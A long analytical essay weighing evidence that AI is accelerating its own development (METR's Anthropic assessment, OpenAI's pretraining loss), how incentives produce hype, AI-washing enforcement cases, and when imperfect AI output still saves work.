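The newest argument for continued growth is that AI now speeds up its own development. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training and headcount and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

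METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

The public evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. It rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa, in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from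 all developers, its estimate was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding the company back. This is among the most important findings for anyone extrapolating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusions but regrets that readers can't see the analysis behind this finding.

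Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment, and it was willing to contradict the company that controlled its access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) replied that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. I put more weight on the direction of METR's finding than on the number.

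Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speedup in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

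In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains how a large speed-up in people's work could only double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. For progress to double while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10.

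This is close to the employees' figure, but the match only weakly supports either estimate. If labour accounted for two thirds of the result instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

Whether AI's help with research can compound also depends on Cotra's point about easy discoveries. Davidson describes the usual test, a ratio called *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the models he describes, if *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI brings on the next one faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the gains and the process dies out. Estimating *r* requires figures for algorithmic progress, which Anthropic redacted.

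### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a rival reading of METR's result. The best models across the industry began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and OpenAI was responsible for nearly all of that change. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and the industry as a whole did not speed up again. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year or so after OpenAI did, in which case AI's help with research explains much less of the speed-up.

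METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by another forum user, redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This version also fits quite well and implies a smaller lasting acceleration.

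Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a general speed-up. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration in the lab's own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and although the new model scored above the trend, Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

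In an interview covered by The News International in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because if discoveries keep getting harder, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so the October report remains the better guide to Google's pace.

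OpenAI's data show an acceleration, and a sharper one than Anthropic's. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would instead predict a slowdown.

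However, the long flat stretch before the break makes the later fall look steeper. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, projecting the new slope forward would be a mistake, because a backlog of research gains can be cleared only once.

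Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. OpenAI's record is strong evidence that pretraining has started improving again, but much weaker evidence that capability as a whole is growing seven times as fast.

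### Steady growth from a stack of S-curves

A backlog, a late start on reasoning training and help from AI would each speed up progress only temporarily. The overall trend could still continue, because one boost can follow another.

Airspeed records show how a trend can outlast the technologies behind it. In 1939 a German propeller aircraft reached 755 km/h, and propeller aircraft went little faster for the next thirty years. Jets then took the record, reaching 976 km/h in 1945, and in 1976 an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets flew at 3,530 km/h. Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in the record. Each improved quickly and then approached its limit, but the record kept rising because a better engine was ready in time.

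A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Suppose a new method arrives every year and follows the same curve as the last one, but ten times as high. The total then grows tenfold a year, although each curve levels off. If new methods arrived only every two years, the total would grow about 3.2-fold a year. If they stopped arriving, it would level off with the last curve.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes AI's recent speed to a temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning. A developer that raises the share of its computing power spent on this training from 1% to 50% increases the amount fifty-fold without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double the share, and further growth requires more total computing power. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures for November 2026 still show tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had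 not started by then.

Extrapolating the curve is therefore a bet that somebody will find the next method before the current one reaches its limit. In 1939 the equivalent bet was on the jet engine, which engineers had run on test stands but not yet flown, and the bet succeeded. The same bet would have failed in 1976. Lindy's law would have predicted that the speed record would keep rising for about 70 more years, but nobody has beaten the 1976 speed. A rocket plane launched from a bomber had already flown twice as fast, so physics wasn't the obstacle. Alexander thinks no one had enough reason to pay for anything better.

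AI developers have plenty of reason to spend money at the moment, and their researchers can test ideas faster than before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so finding the next method probably still depends on people.

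In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that the labs are content to scale for now and would all look for a new approach if scaling stopped working. That seems likely, but they would be starting the search late. A forecast of year-long tasks by autumn 2028 could still hold if the gap between methods lasted a few months, but not if it lasted as long as the one in speech recognition.

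## The case that incentives produce hype

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three need investors, customers and recruits to believe in AI's future. Some sceptics think this need explains today's expectations better than any trend in AI progress does. They argue that if bold promises bring in money and attention and cautious ones don't, bold promises will spread even if everyone making them is sincere.

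### How a promise becomes an obligation

The theory behind this argument predates the present boom. Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers promise that a technique will do something useful. A funder pays for a project because of that promise and sets targets that the researchers then have to meet. Rivals start their own projects because they fear being left out if the promise comes true. After a few rounds, people would lose their jobs and reputations if they gave up.

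One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. European governments and manufacturers backed an analogue system for years and gave it up in 1993, as digital television was overtaking it. High-definition television did arrive, as promised, but much of the money had gone into the wrong method.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the field of that name. Sociologists in the field call expectations "performative", meaning that describing a future prompts others to act, for example by investing, and their actions help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because investors have to keep paying while nobody can yet show that it is useful. Promoters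 oversell a technology partly because they have to convince several audiences at once, and disappointment follows because results usually take longer than expected (Joly and Le Renard, 2021).

Expecting progress can also help bring it about. In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers later planned their research around that forecast, each assuming that its competitors would keep pace, and the doubling went on for decades. The same process may have partly driven AI progress, since promises attracted the money that bought the chips. If so, a loss of confidence could itself slow progress.

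### Who gains, and how

A founder with no revenue has little to show investors except a forecast. Suppose a venture fund puts equal sums into twenty start-ups and expects nineteen to fail. The survivor has to return twenty times the fund's stake in it for the fund to break even, so a founder who honestly promises to triple the money isn't worth backing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) goes further and says that venture investors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

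Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, which nobody can check today. Ordinary hype about a product lasts until customers try it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can, but researchers disagree about the definition, and nobody has settled what it would be used for, when it will arrive or how it will make money. Promoters can adjust the promise on each of these points. According to press reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

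The paper also lists shifting dates. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and by January 2025 he was saying that his company knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought in October 2024 that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves says that such shifts often reflect funding cycles and competition. That may be so, but these dates come from different people who were predicting different things. Showing that funding influenced the forecasts would require comparing one person's forecasts with that person's fundraising over several years.

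A larger weakness of the theory of deep hype is that it can explain why investors believe in AGI whether or not they are right, so it can't help anyone decide whether they are. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the visible success of chatbots as lending credibility to a fiction, but people with sound expectations would also raise them after a real success.

Listed companies have products and revenue, so they depend less on the distant future. But a convincing AI story still supports their share price and helps them defend heavy spending to shareholders. Their executives have more to lose from an outright lie than a founder who has run out of money does, but they can get a similar effect by choosing which true facts to stress. Investors currently worry about circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Both companies can then report growth,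 although little of the money came from outside.

Consultancies sell advice about the future, and clients who expect upheaval buy more of it. Start-ups cite the consultancies' forecasts in their pitches and journalists cite them in news stories, often without mentioning that the forecasters also sell help preparing for the changes they predict.

Journalists want stories that are easy to tell, and machines that seem to think make good ones. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a new kind of computer to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Sixty years later an article in the same newspaper said that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, "seemed to express insight". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, who cite both passages in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), don't put all the blame on reporters. They think a journalist may be justified in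 using a term that researchers already use in their papers. But companies and researchers then borrow the language of the headlines, and investors reward whoever tells the most exciting version of the story.

Governments both hear these claims and make them. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how the think tank RAND and others in military circles have compared AGI to nuclear technology and warned of an arms race between the United States and China. A minister who thinks AGI unlikely may still fund it, because even a small chance that a rival gets it first seems intolerable. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres. Companies can then cite official alarm as a sign that their forecasts are serious, even if officials first heard those forecasts from the companies.

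### Words with two meanings

Researchers compete for grants, publications and attention, and a good project name helps with all of these. Bender claims "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop on assorted problems, including programming languages, neural networks and computational complexity. They needed a label that would tie these together, appeal to the funder and distinguish their project from Norbert Wiener's rival programme, cybernetics. The proposal also offered the "conjecture" that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender thinks calling this a conjecture let them build on it without having to defend it.

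This is a fair account of the name's origin, but it doesn't show that the field lacked substance. The mathematician Richard Bellman said he chose the name "dynamic programming" partly to shield his work from an official who disliked research, and dynamic programming works very well. Bender also claims that the label groups separate, purpose-built systems together and so creates the illusion of one flexible machine. That claim is less accurate than it used to be. It still holds for systems that predict protein shapes, but the general-purpose model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis can also translate and write software.

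LaCroix and colleagues coined the term "strategic polysemy" for cases where a familiar word has acquired a narrow technical meaning and a speaker benefits from both meanings. They also coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using such a word to suggest its everyday meaning, then claiming only the technical one when somebody objects.

"Reasoning" is their clearest example. The paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the method "elicits reasoning". Technical reports on GPT-4 and on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then presented chain-of-thought as a source of better reasoning, without the caveat. "Agent" is another example. In everyday speech, an agent has intentions and may be morally responsible. LaCroix and colleagues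 describe an AI agent as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. Google describes agents as pursuing goals with a degree of autonomy, and journalists soon asked in headlines who was to blame when agents "screw up".

By "strategic", LaCroix and colleagues mean that the language's misleading effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. They don't accuse everyone who talks this way of deceit. Researchers could measure whether the words inflate expectations, for instance by giving two groups of readers different descriptions of the same system and asking each group what the system could do. Some of the paper's examples fit poorly. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's fabrications, wrongly suggests a mind that perceives things, but it is poor advertising because it draws attention to a fault. And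 models that write out intermediate steps score higher on many tests, regardless of what the process is called.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is the "hype cycle" from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. It is a curve on which expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a peak, fall sharply into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gradually to a plateau, where people use the technology productively. Optimists cite the curve to argue that a crash in AI would be temporary, while pessimists cite it to argue that one is due.

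Scholars whose work Belsunces Gonçalves reviews have called the model inaccurate, too simple and a folk theory. It also fits the historical record poorly. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 onwards. Of the more than 200 technologies featured, more than fifty appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as drawn. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

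On those figures, a technology that has just crashed is more likely to stay down than to recover, so the curve is a poor source of reassurance. Nor does it prove that a crash is coming, since plenty of other technologies spread without one. AI also fits the curve poorly, because it has already had two winters and the curve has only one trough. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement, so it is hard to prove a placement wrong.

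### Doubt has its rewards

Critics can raise expectations too. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its product and objects only to the consequences. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomed the growing volume of writing about technology's problems but thought some of it had this fault. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw passes on an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing extraordinarily effective ways of making people buy things, which Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch.

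Many people say that incentives also produce warnings that AI could destroy humanity. In May 2023 Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of advanced AI, while Gary Marcus told the same hearing that AGI was not close, "despite all of the media hype". Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman has another venture, Worldcoin, which promotes an identity and payment system for the age of AI. Altman therefore stands to gain from selling both the technology and a remedy for some of its effects.

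A company may well enjoy hearing that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but that isn't evidence either way about whether the product is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, has no AI system to sell. Alarm can also bring regulation that companies would rather avoid. Criti-hype is a fair complaint about a critic who relied on the company's claims about what its system could do, but not about one who tested the system.

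Confident scepticism also attracts readers. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu suggests that Zitron, a popular critic of the AI industry, draws readers partly because he is angry and seems to have numbers on his side. Luu quotes Michał Zalewski, a security researcher, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". An edgy opinion attracts attention, which encourages a stronger one, and eventually the opinion becomes a personal brand that its owner can't easily drop. Someone who says that AI has some merit and also some hype gets little reaction, or scorn from both camps. Luu respects the reasoning of another critic, whitequark, whose audience is much smaller. Comparing two writers gives weak evidence, since audiences differ for many reasons, but the mechanism is plausible and applies equally to writers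 who promise a utopia.

Readers have something to gain too. *Notes on "Notes on Hype"*, in The New Inquiry, argues that hardly anyone fully believes hype, and that imagining a gullible public lets everyone else feel clever. Sceptics can also have a financial interest, since doubts about language models help Yann LeCun's company much as confidence in them helps Altman's.

### What a motive does to the evidence

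If both sides have motives, pointing them out can't decide who is right. A person who profits from a claim may still be telling the truth. But the motive changes how strong the claim is as evidence, and probability theory gives a way to calculate the change.

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When new evidence arrives, the rule is

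new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that a breakthrough is near if one is, and a 60% chance if one isn't, because the announcement helps it raise money either way. The announcement then multiplies the odds that a breakthrough is near by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Someone who had put the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should now have odds of 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of about 27%. If the company had only a 10% chance of making the announcement when no breakthrough was near, the odds would rise ninefold and the probability would reach 69%.

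In this example, the company's silence would be more informative than its announcement. The company stays silent with probability 0.1 if the breakthrough is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so silence divides the odds of a near breakthrough by four and lowers its probability from 20% to about 6%. This holds only if the company has no other reason to keep quiet, such as hiding its methods from competitors.

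The calculation also shows why it is a mistake to treat a company's obvious motive as a refutation of its claim. The reply "they would say that, wouldn't they?", taken literally, means the company would be equally likely to make the announcement whether or not it was true. The odds are then multiplied by one, so someone who gave the claim a 20% probability before should still give it 20% afterwards. The announcement should lower that probability only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

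Repeated announcements add less evidence than they seem to. Five independent announcements that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 7.6, raising the probability from 20% to 65%. But if four of the companies are reacting to the first, or if all five are raising money from the same excited investors, the five announcements may provide little more evidence than a single one. A news report that only repeats an announcement adds no evidence.

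The incentive to hype matters much less when anyone can check the evidence. Anthropic had good reason to want people to believe that its model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians outside the company ran the computer check of the proof. If a false proof would pass with a probability of 0.001 and a correct one with a probability of 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 900. The company's motive doesn't change that figure. Its motive would matter if Anthropic went on to claim that the proof shows superintelligence is near, since no program can check that claim.

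A claim is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Google DeepMind's report in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress was unhelpful to a company that sells AI, so it deserves more weight than a boast would. Spending is weaker evidence than it looks. When a company spends billions on chips, its managers may believe in the technology or may fear being left behind, and they are often spending other people's money. METR's study of Anthropic falls in between, because outsiders did the analysis but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

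### When a false claim breaks the law

The law can make claims more informative by penalising false ones. In the example, if the threat of punishment cut the chance of a false announcement from 0.6 to 0.3, the announcement would be twice as strong as evidence. In the United States, two agencies police false or exaggerated claims about AI, known as "AI washing" by analogy with "greenwashing". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors from such claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers.

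The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used AI to predict which companies and trends were about to succeed. Carrier Management (2024) reported that it made false claims from 2019 to 2023, starting before ChatGPT appeared. The firms settled without admitting the findings and paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively. That June the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) quotes the SEC's enforcement chief, who described the scheme as "old school" fraud with new buzzwords.

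Later cases have brought heavier consequences for individuals. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the prosecution of the former head of Kubient, an advertising company whose AI tool had supposedly detected fraud in hundreds of millions of rows of data that it had never analysed. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The paper also covers Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said used AI to complete purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. His case is the first of its kind to head towards trial, so courts have not yet decided how far liability for AI washing extends.

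The FTC began an enforcement sweep in September 2024, announcing that firms had "seized on the hype surrounding AI". One target was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and promised to replace the $200 billion legal industry. The FTC said the product could not substitute for a human lawyer.

In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations from people's phones and other devices and use them to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleges that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists at a large markup. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims*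 (2026) notes that the service would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised. The case could illustrate criti-hype, because anyone who had warned the public about the eavesdropping would have been advertising a product that didn't exist.

DLA Piper counts this as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. But in December 2025 the agency withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, and said the charge that Rytr had given others the means to deceive was too broad. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April that these cases encourage growth in the AI market by removing bad actors.

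The SEC's August 2026 case against GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI products, matters more for forecasts. SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors from 2019 to 2024, using revenue projections that rose as high as $250 million by 2024. It also alleges that the marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable, and that the advertised customer waiting list did not exist. The SEC alleged only negligence, which means a founder can break the law with a forecast he sincerely believes if he should have known it had no reasonable basis. The company and its founder settled without admitting the allegations.

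Some recent cases involve AI in name only. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that in October the SEC sued two shell companies over a cryptocurrency platform with imaginary AI trading signals, which took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. The organisers allegedly posed as advisers from well-known financial firms, which would have worked with any fashionable technology.

The penalties are often too small to deter much. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2% of what the company had raised. The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI, which sold business software and licences, made false claims about performance, earnings and refunds. Customers lost roughly $19 million, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the full judgment, CFO Dive reports. The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. Its total fell to 348 in the year to September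 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although its leaders say they don't measure success by case counts.

Nearly all of these cases concern facts that a regulator can check, such as whether a tool existed or whether customers were waiting. A prediction that AI will transform civilisation contains no such facts, so the grandest promises carry the least legal risk. What large companies tell investors about their finances is easier to check. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, amid investors' fears of a bubble fed by circular deals (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said its main concern was that investors "know what they're getting into".

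## The case that imperfect output can still be useful

The firms accused of AI washing had mostly sold tools that did not exist or did not do what they advertised. A harder dispute concerns tools that work much of the time but also make mistakes. Critics often treat the mistakes as proof that a tool is worthless. Defenders reply that its value also depends on what people would do without it, how much work it takes to check the output, and how much damage the uncaught errors do.

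### A search engine with a lasting flaw

When Google launched Google Scholar, its search engine for academic papers, in 2004, librarians found gaps in its coverage and mistakes in its records. Nobody could say exactly what it indexed, and some librarians decided that it could never be useful. Twenty years later, many researchers began their searches there, although Google had still not published a full list of its contents. Aaron Tay, in *Learning from Google Scholar*, explains that researchers learned to work around the flaw by using Scholar for what it did well and other databases when missing a paper would matter. Tay concludes that a flawed tool can still be useful, and that librarians should remember this when they judge AI search tools.

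Tay chose this example knowing how it turned out. Experts have also dismissed many flawed products that stayed useless, but people rarely write about those. The Scholar example therefore shows that a lasting flaw doesn't always make a product useless, but not how often it does. Tay also admits that the comparison suits AI that finds or ranks papers better than AI that writes answers. A reader who opens a paper soon notices if Scholar has the wrong date for it, but an invented claim in a fluent summary looks just like a true one. Tay thinks this is a reason to teach people to check the output rather than to reject the tools.

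Some well-known critics accept that language models have uses. According to Tay, Gary Marcus calls them useful for coding, brainstorming and writing. Emily Bender is much more sceptical but allows for "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, in which someone describes a word they can't remember. These answers take almost no effort to check, because people usually recognise the word when they see it.

### Compared with human judgement

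In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht makes a similar argument about software that predicts things like which prisoners will reoffend or which job applicants will perform well. He is responding to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which he reads as a call to abandon such software. Somebody still has to decide whom to release or hire, so Inzlicht compares the software with parole boards and interviewers. He reports that unstructured interviews predict job performance less well than scores based on structured data, and that parole boards keep some low-risk prisoners in jail while releasing riskier ones.

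Inzlicht's best example is a flawed healthcare algorithm. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used the cost of a patient's past care to measure need, and less had been spent on Black patients because they faced barriers to getting care. Once the researchers had found the cause, they could change the formula and remove most of the bias. Inzlicht doubts that anyone could do the same with a biased doctor. But hospitals were already using the algorithm when the researchers found the fault, and a bad formula affects every patient it scores.

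Inzlicht is right about what to compare, though the comparison can be hard to make. When a parole board refuses to release someone, nobody learns what that prisoner would have done outside, so many of the board's mistakes are never discovered. Human judgment is also not always the only alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest holding lotteries after an initial selection, and Inzlicht accepts that a lottery can make sense where prediction hardly works.

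### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. An AI draft takes 5 minutes to get and 15 to check. The worker judges it right 70% of the time, and otherwise throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time is

5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes.

If trying a tool takes a third as long as doing the task by hand, and its drafts fail three times in ten, using it saves more than a third of the time on average, even though each failed draft means doing the task by hand. The tool breaks even when its success rate equals the time spent trying it divided by the time the task takes by hand, which in this example is one third.

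Imperfect output can save time because checking work is often quicker than producing it. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, the business professor Ethan Mollick applies this reasoning to tasks that took experts seven hours on average. Checking the AI's version took about an hour, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. An expert who checks every output and redoes the 28% that fall short would spend an average of 1 + 0.28 × 7, or about 3 hours, per task, saving 4. Mollick puts the saving at 3 hours, which leaves an hour for writing instructions and waiting.

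The tasks come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. The paper uses nearly the same formula and notes that the benefit shrinks once it includes reviewing and redoing work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates that GPT-5, an earlier model, makes experts only 1.12 times as fast if they redo every failed draft from scratch, but could make them up to 3.56 times as fast if fixing failures took no time. The experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, so even an instant, flawless model could make them only about 3.7 times as fast if they reviewed everything. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of 100 times, which counts only the model's own time.

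### Errors that nobody catches

All these sums assume that the check never fails. Suppose 2% of tasks go out with an unnoticed error, and each such error adds 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, of work. That adds 0.02 × 1,200 = 24 minutes to the average task. The total is now 62 minutes, so the worker would do better without the tool, even though they catch 30 of the 32 bad drafts in every 100.

People working by hand make mistakes too. If they let the same kind of error through in 1% of tasks, the average time per task by hand rises to 72 minutes, and the tool saves time again. Whether the tool is worthwhile therefore depends on how many more errors get through with it than without it. In this example, it stops being worthwhile at about 1.8 extra errors per hundred tasks.

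If errors waste little time, it may be best not to check at all. When a bad draft wastes only 10 minutes, using every draft unchecked takes 5 + 0.32 × 10, or about 8 minutes per task. Brainstorming is like this, since a bad idea wastes little more than the time it takes to read.

### A proof that a computer can check

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as favourable a case as the argument could have. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read with care. Yet the fastest independent program checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several separately written checkers had accepted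 the proof, and two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

How often Claude went wrong along the way therefore makes no difference to the result. Checking took little effort, an undetected error was extremely unlikely, and mathematicians had failed to solve the problem since 1859, so a method that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would still have been worth using.

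People still had to check that the statement meant what mathematicians intended, because a program can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement. Here the statement was short, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. New AI-written results often lack this advantage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers should run several tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, and that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically. One such case is a set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, and a sign error has already forced the retraction of three papers that had none.

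Mathematicians can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Mathematicians who want to understand the ideas still have much of the work to do.

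As Marcus argued, most other work has nothing like Lean. No program can confirm, for instance, that a contract protects the client.

### Invented court cases

In 2023 a federal judge in New York punished two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a database of similar incidents. It held 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count leaves out fabrications that courts didn't notice.

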